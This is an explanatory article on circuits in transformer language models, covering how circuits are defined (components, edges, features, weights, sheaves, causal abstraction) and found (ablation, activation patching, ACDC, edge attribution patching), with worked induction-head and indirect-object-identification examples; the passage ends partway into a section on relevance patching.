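# Circuits in language models as subnetworks of weights: how they are defined and found, and what is known about how they form

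## What is a circuit in a language model?

In neural network research, a circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable piece of the network's computation. In a language model, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, that piece might be comparing two numbers or continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by examining its internals. Nobody writes those internals by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

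Barez and colleagues represent a model as a computational graph, in which information flows along edges between nodes. They define a circuit as a subgraph, a subset of these nodes and edges that together contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers differ on whether a circuit consists of whole components, the connections between them or individual weights.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

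Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the computation compactly. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) per token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the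 vector at a single position. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

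An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, its neurons, often four times the vector's length. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron (for example, replacing negative values with zero), then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in many passages of real text. The loss measures how low a probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and a lower probability means a higher loss. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way. Training stops after a very large number of these steps, and the weights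 then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, such as the vectors in the residual stream, and they are recomputed for each input.

### Features joined by weights

Researchers were trying to look inside neural networks before transformers existed. In the early 1990s, for instance, they extracted simple state machines from networks that process sequences. The current research programme and its use of the word "circuit" go back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that networks contain features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to a property of the input, and that weights connect these features into circuits. They also proposed, on evidence they called anecdotal, that similar features and circuits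 form in different models.

One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights connect it to window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom, so the weights encode a rule for recognising a car. The team also built a replacement for the neurons that detect curves, setting its weights by hand to follow their account of how the originals worked, and it behaved much like the trained version. They had expected something messy and were surprised at how much they could learn from reading the weights. A proposed circuit in this sense is also falsifiable, since anyone who understands it should be able to predict what editing a weight will do.

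A team at Anthropic that included Olah applied the idea to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because the residual stream is a plain sum, as in the formula above, a late layer can directly use the output of a much earlier one. Multiplying the output matrix of the earlier component by the input matrix of the later one shows how strongly the two connect. The models they studied were drastically simplified, with at most two layers and no MLPs, which the team named as a major weakness of the work.

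Reading weights this way is easiest when each neuron represents one thing, but neurons often represent several. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues noted that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. They also found that InceptionV1 detects cars separately from other things in one layer, then spreads the car feature over neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, a term that now means storing more concepts than the network has dimensions.

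Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature also registers weakly as several others. But rare features are seldom active together, and the nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. Geometry also helps, because a space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

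Superposition makes the weights hard to interpret as well as the neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that if features overlap in two layers, the weights between those layers must overlap too. Even if every feature were identified correctly, many of the connections calculated between them would serve no purpose and exist only because the features share space. In one of their toy models, the useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. They think this may be the main obstacle to analysing a whole model, as opposed to its behaviour on one prompt, though they present the note as preliminary. It is also unsettled how far superposition explains what happens inside large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, partly because neurons can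 acquire several meanings even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### The induction head, step by step

The best understood circuit in language models involves only attention heads. In the text "Mr Dursley was thin. Mr D", a tokeniser might split *Dursley* into *D, urs, ley*. A good guess for the token after the final *D* is then *urs*, because *urs* followed *D* earlier in the text, though general knowledge of English wouldn't suggest it. An induction head is an attention head that continues such repeated patterns with the help of a head in an earlier layer.

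Each attention head has four weight matrices. For the current position *i* and every position *j* up to and including it, the head computes a score

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q\,x_i)\cdot(W_K\,x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector at position *i*. The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ the key. After a rescaling, softmax turns the scores into fractions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head is said to attend most to the positions with the largest fractions. It then adds to the residual stream at position *i* the vector

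$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

An attention head uses its query and key matrices only to compute attention scores, so these matrices determine which positions it attends to. The value and output matrices affect only what the head adds, so they determine what it copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues analyse the two pairs separately, calling them the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

A single layer of heads cannot manage the Dursley example in general. Its keys depend only on the token at each position and on where it stands, and nothing about *urs* by itself marks it as the token that followed *D*. Two layers can do it. In the first layer, a previous-token head has query-key weights that favour the position one step back, whatever the token there. Its output-value weights copy that token's identity into a part of the residual stream that the current token's own embedding leaves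 largely free. Afterwards each position holds a record of its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | … | Mr | D |
| Copied predecessor | none | Mr | D | urs | … | full stop | Mr |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 9, its query matrix extracts the current token, *D*. Its key matrix extracts the copied predecessor at each position, not the token itself. Only the key at position 3 matches, so the head attends there rather than to the earlier *D* at position 2, whose key holds *Mr*. Its output-value weights then use the token at position 3, *urs*, to add a vector that the unembedding matrix converts into a higher logit for *urs*.

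The link between the two heads is a product of weights, the induction head's key matrix times the previous-token head's output and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and in small two-layer models it was often the only substantial connection between heads of different layers. They tested the account in two ways. First, they gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics would be useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the eigenvalues of the matching and copying matrices. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some combination of tokens matches itself or raises its own logits, and the induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. This is good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits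 of some tokens it should copy.

Reading weights becomes much harder once a model has MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. By this test they found induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters, including one that also matched words across English, French and German. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they saw signs of a different one. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous *D* and copies its position, 2, to the current token. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 3.

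### Intervening on the model

Ablation means removing a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. In the Dursley example, setting the output of the previous-token head to zero leaves position 3 with no record of *D*. The induction head then has nothing to match, so the probability of *urs* should fall even though the induction head itself is untouched. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across a range of smaller models. They measured how much better each model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a rough gauge of how well it uses context. In small models without MLPs, almost all of that advantage came from induction heads. For models with MLPs, they regard the result as only suggestive, because heads and MLPs may produce the effect jointly. Ablating one head at a time can also miss heads that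 do similar work, since removing only one of them may have little effect.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input and measures how the output changes. Suppose the other input is "Mr Dawson was thin. Mr D", with *aw* as the expected continuation. If the induction head does the copying, inserting its output at the last position of the Dawson text into the Dursley run should raise support for *aw* and lower it for *urs*. The matching step can be tested by instead inserting the previous-token head's output at position 3 from a text that begins "Mr Bursley". Position 3 then carries a record of *B* as the preceding token, so the match with *D* fails and *urs* loses support, although the token at position 3 has not changed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention and causal tracing among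 the technique's other names. According to the paper's forum version, patched outputs typically fall somewhere between those of the two unpatched runs, so an experimenter usually has to interpret a partial change. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of the method in use and little agreement on how to choose among them.

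All of this describes the weights after training. GPT-2 has a second route, which suggests that more than one arrangement of weights can produce the same predictions. Even a complete description of the finished circuit therefore does not explain why gradient descent arrived at this arrangement, or why induction heads appear abruptly early in training even though every step of gradient descent is small.

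## Is a circuit a set of components, of connections or of weights?

Researchers can describe the induction circuit simply as two attention heads. A more detailed description adds that the previous-token head feeds the induction head's key, rather than its query or value. The most detailed includes only the weights in both heads that do the copying and matching. Researchers use "circuit" for all three. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, survey the competing uses and quote Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who called it "a fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". The choice of definition determines what an experimenter can remove. For example, a search that keeps or discards whole heads cannot separate the weights that do the copying and matching from the others in the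 same head.

### Heads, edges and features

Most circuit research starts from a computational graph, which researchers can draw because the residual stream is a sum. Take a transformer with one layer, two attention heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, an MLP $f$ and a starting vector $x_0$. Yu and colleagues write its output as

$$x_1 = x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0) + f\big(x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0)\big)$$

Each term in a component's input becomes an edge into that component. In this example, each head has one incoming edge, the MLP has three and the output has four. The number of edges grows quickly with the size of the model because each component takes input from every component in earlier layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs but about 32,500 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

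In the graph $G = (V, E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, a component circuit is a subset of the nodes, $V_C \subseteq V$, together with all the edges of $G$ that join them. Mathematicians call this an induced subgraph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Wang and colleagues used the same term in 2022 for what they were looking for in GPT-2, though they drew the graph somewhat differently. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". IOI has since become the most common test case in the field.

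An edge circuit is a subset of the edges, $E_C \subseteq E$, and a component drops out only when it has lost all its edges. ACDC, an automated search method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, uses this definition. A set of edges specifies details that a list of components leaves out, such as which of the induction head's three inputs the previous-token head feeds.

In a feature circuit the nodes are directions in activation space. An activation vector $x$ is approximated as

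$$x \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\,\varphi_i$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $a_i(x)$ is how active it is. The edges then represent the influence of earlier features on later ones. The definition that Barez and colleagues give, $C \subseteq G$, covers this case as well, because it allows either components or features as nodes. It is also closest to the original use of the word in *Zoom In*. But a transformer does not come with a list of its features. Researchers usually get one by training a second, smaller network on the model's activations, and the list depends on the text they use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of refusing harmful requests. Feature lists learned from general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusal, while lists learned from chat transcripts had one. Two teams could therefore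 draw different feature graphs of the same model before they had studied any behaviour at all.

### Weights, masked or split

Some researchers look for circuits among the weights themselves. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's weights and $f(x;\theta)$ its output on input $x$. A weight subnetwork is a mask $m$ with one entry, 0 or 1, for each weight, and it computes

$$f(x;\, m \odot \theta), \qquad m \in \{0,1\}^{|\theta|}$$

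where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that a 0 in the mask deletes a weight. Theorists often have something like this in mind. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, gloss circuits as "subnetworks, or weight structures". Forcing all the weights of a head to share one mask value turns the weight mask back into a choice of whole heads.

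A weight mask cannot replace a choice of edges, however. A component applies its input matrix to the whole residual stream, so deleting an entry of that matrix changes the input it receives from all earlier components. Yu and colleagues therefore use two masks, $m_\theta$ over weights and $m_E$ over edges.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of selecting among them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat $\theta$ as a single vector and look for vectors that add up to it:

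$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$$

Each $\theta_c$ is as long as $\theta$ and can assign a value to every weight in the model. They want these parts, which they call parameter components, to meet four requirements:

- The parts sum to the original weights (parameter-faithfulness).
- Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
- The parts that an input needs are enough to compute the output, whichever of the others the experimenter also keeps.
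- Each part is as simple as possible.

Storing whole copies of the parameters $\theta$ would take a lot of memory, so in practice each weight matrix $W$ is split into subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$. Each subcomponent reads along the direction $V_c$ and writes along the direction $U_c$. A remainder term makes the sum exact. Masking single weights is a special case in which every subcomponent has just one nonzero entry.

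### One matrix, two splits

A very small example shows what that special case can miss. Suppose a layer only doubles its two-dimensional input, so that its weight matrix is $2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. One way to split it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

Another is to separate the two diagonal entries:

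$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{2e_1e_1^\top}_{P_1} + \underbrace{2e_2e_2^\top}_{P_2}$$

where $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$. All four parts have the form $UV^\top$, and both sums are exact. Now suppose that the layer only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Input | Output of *A* | Output of *B* | Output of *P*₁ | Output of *P*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
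| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |

On (1, 1), only *A* contributes to the output, because *B* reads only along the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the input. On (1, −1), only *B* contributes. *P*₁ and *P*₂ both contribute on both inputs. *A* and *B* are therefore the right way to divide this layer if the goal is to use few parts on each input.

A mask over single entries of $2I$ cannot recover *A* or *B*, because their off-diagonal entries of 1 and −1 cancel in the sum. The mask can only delete the 2s on the diagonal, and deleting either one gives a wrong output on both inputs. Someone searching over masks would therefore conclude that both weights are used for both inputs and that the layer has no separate parts.

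Which split is right depends on the data. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each would need only one of *P*₁ and *P*₂ but both *A* and *B*. If all four inputs were equally common, both splits would need an average of 1.5 parts per input. The choice also depends on the standard used. Someone who preferred parts with few nonzero entries would choose *P*₁ and *P*₂ whatever the data.

The same arithmetic applies when one weight serves several behaviours, as researchers expect from superposition. The top-left 2 in the matrix is the sum of a 1 from *A* and a 1 from *B*, and splitting it this way allows for each behaviour using some of the weight's value. Masks for two behaviours can overlap, but each mask keeps the shared weight at its full value. Component and edge circuits are coarser still, because a head that takes part in two behaviours goes into both circuits whole.

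The opposite problem arises when several heads share a single computation. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and found that the subcomponents in its attention layers typically spanned more than one head. A circuit made of heads would have to include every head involved, along with everything else those heads do. A weight mask can select weights from several heads, but it can only keep or remove whole entries of the matrices. This favours the decomposition view for attention layers, but the evidence so far comes from a model far smaller than those in commercial use.

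### Circuits and sheaves

Each of these definitions is incomplete without a rule for what happens to the parts left out. If an experimenter cuts the edge from the MLP to the output in the one-layer model above, zeroing leaves $x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0)$, while patching replaces the missing term with the MLP's output on another input or its average output.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the sheaf paper, that patching is too lenient because a patched value often still carries information about the original input. In an IOI experiment, for example, an average over many similar prompts would keep whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The rest of the model then still contributes to the task, which the circuit is supposed to do alone.

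They later introduced the word "sheaf" for a subset of edges and weights that still performs the task when everything else is zero. Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the sheaf paper, apply the term only to edges. Some circuits fail when run by themselves. ACDC's circuit for IOI scored 51.6% when Yu and colleagues tested it this way, and guessing between the two names would score 50%. A different method in the same comparison found a set of edges that scored 100%, so ACDC's low score doesn't show that edges are the wrong unit.

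Critics of zeroing, including Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues, object that it pushes the model into states it never reaches in normal use. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may rely on that vector, and deleting it could break them even if the head does nothing specific to the task. Yu and colleagues reject the objection and treat zeroing as a harder test that the circuits fail. The dispute is partly about what a circuit is for. An engineer who wants a module that runs by itself needs the constant vector and should count it as part of the mechanism, while someone asking what makes the model choose Mary over John can reasonably treat it as background. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what value replaced everything outside the circuit.

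### Circuits are relative to a task

A circuit also depends on a set of inputs. Chen and colleagues write that researchers usually define a task by assembling a dataset, then search for a subgraph that accounts for the model's performance on it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a circuit of a model *h* on a task *S* as a causal graph that takes its inputs from *S* and gives the same output as *h* on them.

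In the IOI sentence above, the correct name is also the first name. If every prompt in the dataset had that order, a subgraph that repeated the first name would qualify as a circuit for the task, but it would fail on a prompt beginning "When John and Mary went to the store". The formal definition is also easy to satisfy, because a graph that computes the whole of *h* always meets it. A circuit is informative because it is small, but the paper mentions minimality only in its informal description.

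*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which one discovery method returned markedly different circuits after researchers paraphrased the prompts. Formally, two sets of prompts are two tasks, so their circuits can differ. But the difference is a problem for anyone who wants the circuit for a concept, because a person would say that both sets test the same thing.

Whether a circuit passes also depends on which output is measured. Conmy and colleagues compared the circuit's probabilities with the full model's across the whole vocabulary. Yu and colleagues consider this too strict for a circuit that only has to choose the right name, and they measure its accuracy on the task instead. A circuit can be accurate on the task without matching the full model's probabilities.

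Parameter decomposition depends less on the choice of task, because researchers fit the parts to a broad sample of text before asking which ones a given behaviour needs. The parts still depend on the data, as the $2I$ example shows.

### Causal abstraction

The field has no agreed formal definition to settle these questions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) says that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and lists precise definitions of features, circuits and mechanisms among the open problems. It points to one proposal, causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) offers as a common foundation for the field.

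Causal abstraction defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $Y_2$, whether the second does, and answers True when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree. The team set the weights of a small network by hand to implement this algorithm.

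To claim that the algorithm describes the network, a researcher first has to supply an alignment. This assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. Neurons can also stay unassigned. In the example, four neurons stand for $Y_1$ and four others for $Y_2$. The network and the algorithm must then agree under intervention:

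$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network, such as fixing some activations. "Solve" means computing all the resulting values. $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as applying the translated intervention to the algorithm.

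On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. A swap then replaces the activations of the four $Y_1$ neurons with those they have on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are now both false, so the answer changes to True, and the network's output must change to True as well. This is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. The team checked by computer that the match holds for every such swap in their network. When it holds only partly, they use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

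When they trained the same kind of network instead of setting its weights by hand, they could not tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm. The algorithm did fit once they learned a suitable rotation of the activations, which amounts to using directions instead of single neurons. The theory allows any reversible change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones.

Circuits in the earlier senses fit into this framework, but as rather weak claims. Geiger and colleagues represent a circuit as a set of connections $C \subseteq V \times V$ that preserves a behaviour when the experimenter ablates all the others. The algorithm matched to the circuit has only three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the other connections are cut. If the behaviour survives, the abstraction holds. This shows that $C$ is enough for the behaviour, but because the algorithm has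 no intermediate steps like $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, it doesn't explain how $C$ produces the behaviour.

Causal abstraction also leaves the choice of units open. Geiger and colleagues intend the framework to work with neurons, directions or whole components, and they treat each choice as a hypothesis to test. The researcher must also decide which interventions to try and how close a match to require. The framework gives weights no special role. In the example, the variables are activations and the weights appear only in the rules that connect them, so an alignment can locate $Y_1$ without identifying the weights that compute it. Sharkey and colleagues noted in January 2025 that work in this tradition had not yet produced a standard set of units for dividing networks into parts.

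## How are circuits found among attention heads and layers?

In practice, most researchers take attention heads and MLPs as their units and search for the ones that a behaviour depends on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure these studies share in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of their examples is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17.

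Researchers pick a behaviour with a clear right answer and write many prompts that produce it. They give each prompt a partner that is as similar as possible but lacks the information the behaviour depends on. For the war sentence, the partner has 1501 in place of 1517, so almost any ending is valid. The choice of partner partly determines which behaviour the circuit explains. In an IOI example from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), replacing one name with a random one changes the task from simply producing the right name to choosing it over a random name.

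The researcher also needs a measure of how well the model does the task. For the war sentence, this is the probability of the endings above 17 minus the probability of the other endings. For a choice between two words, it is usually the logit difference, which is the right word's logit minus the wrong one's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence works for any task. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

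The researcher then patches the model by running it on the original prompt, on its partner, and once more for each part under test, with that part's activation replaced by the one from the other prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts the partner's activation into the original run to test whether the part is necessary, and denoising puts the original activation into the partner's run to test whether the part is sufficient. The researcher usually starts at the output, keeps the parts with large effects, looks for the parts that feed them, and works back to the input. The researcher still has to find out what each remaining part does.

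### The IOI circuit, assembled by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out this procedure by hand for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They built prompts from 15 templates. For the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they measured the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John*. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference between the right name and the repeated name averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The partner prompts had three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no right answer.

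A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left. The circuit does something similar with 26 attention heads, which the team sorted into seven classes. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Class of heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | *went* | first *John* | records that *John* came just before |
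| Duplicate-token | second *John* | first *John* | signals the repeat and where the first *John* is |
| Induction | second *John* | *went* | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final *to* | second *John* | steers the name movers away from *John* |
| Name mover | final *to* | *Mary* | raises the logit of *Mary* |
| Negative name mover | final *to* | *Mary* | lowers the logit of *Mary* |
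| Backup name mover | final *to* | varies | copies *Mary* if the name movers are missing |

The team found most of these heads by working backward from the model's output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. They began with the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching three heads along this route caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average these heads gave *Mary* 59% of their attention, and their output-value weights copied names. When the team fed a name through those weights, it came out among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so they normally push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge and avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

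The team next asked why the name movers attend to *Mary* rather than *John*. They focused on the name movers' queries, because *Mary* comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Path patching into the queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. When all four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first *John*.

The S-inhibition heads read from the second *John*, so earlier heads must already have marked it as a repeat. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and path patching into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads. Unexpectedly, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first *John*, not as a prediction that *went* comes next. The team tested this by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads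 with their outputs on other sentences. When the sentences differed in position information, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the sentences had a different name in the same position, the effect was below 8%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" checked for missing heads by knocking out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, an effect known as self-repair. The paper added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit as backups.

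When the team set every head outside the circuit to its average over the three-name prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they left the MLPs intact, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit is an incomplete account of the mechanism. It was still useful for predicting a weakness. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating *Mary* as well as *John* should confuse it. The model preferred *John* 23% of the time when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the last clause, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated *John* instead.

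### ACDC removes one edge at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates the patching. It takes a computational graph $G$, a set of prompt pairs and a threshold $\tau$. The candidate circuit $H$ starts as the whole graph, and the algorithm visits the nodes from output to input. For each edge $e$ that enters the current node, it does the following:

1. Remove $e$ from $H$, so that this edge and all those removed earlier carry their values from the partner prompt.
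2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now are from the full model's.
3. Leave $e$ out for good if the distance has grown by less than the threshold, that is, if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.

For the war sentence, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Together they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. Other results depended on how ACDC was run. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference for IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing a component that lowers the score looks like an improvement. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny models with known circuits, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from partner prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced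 them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it visited the edges also affected the result.

ACDC is also slow because it runs the model separately for each edge. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, found that it took more than five hours to process 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Scoring every edge with one gradient

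Gradients offer a shortcut. The backward pass that training uses to find the slope of the loss for each weight can also give the slope of any output measure $L$ for each activation. Nanda had proposed using these slopes to estimate the effects of patching, a technique he called attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If an edge carries the activation $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on its partner, the estimated effect of patching it is

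$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges using two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients, however many edges there are. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores.

The formula assumes that the output changes along a straight line between the two activations. It can therefore be wrong for a neuron that replaces negative values with zero. If the neuron's input is 1 on the original prompt and −3 on the partner, the slope at 1 is 1, so the estimated change is −4, but the output only falls from 1 to 0. If the input is −1 on the original prompt and 3 on the partner, the slope at −1 is 0, so the estimated change is 0, but the output rises by 3.

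Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a small model and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates roughly twice the true size. The method fails if $L$ is the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because that divergence is at its minimum before any patching, which makes every slope zero. But a ranking can be useful even if the estimated sizes are wrong, and with other output measures EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

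Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining classifiers, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the way. When the neuron's input goes from 1 to −3, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 after that. The average is ¼, and the estimate is −1, which is correct. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov brought the idea to circuits as EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). In its usual form, the program blends the token embeddings $z$ of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the slopes:

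$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{z_k},\qquad z_k = z_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}})$$

With $m = 1$, this is plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, fewer than the 20 to 300 steps usually recommended for integrated gradients. Their scores still do not closely match the true patching effects, but the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour well. A variant blends the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

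### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching, which multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient $\rho$ instead of the slope. The backward pass computes this coefficient using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In practice, this pass treats several quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the original prompt. They include the attention fractions and the scaling factor in layer normalisation, a step that brings the residual-stream vector to a standard size before it enters a component.

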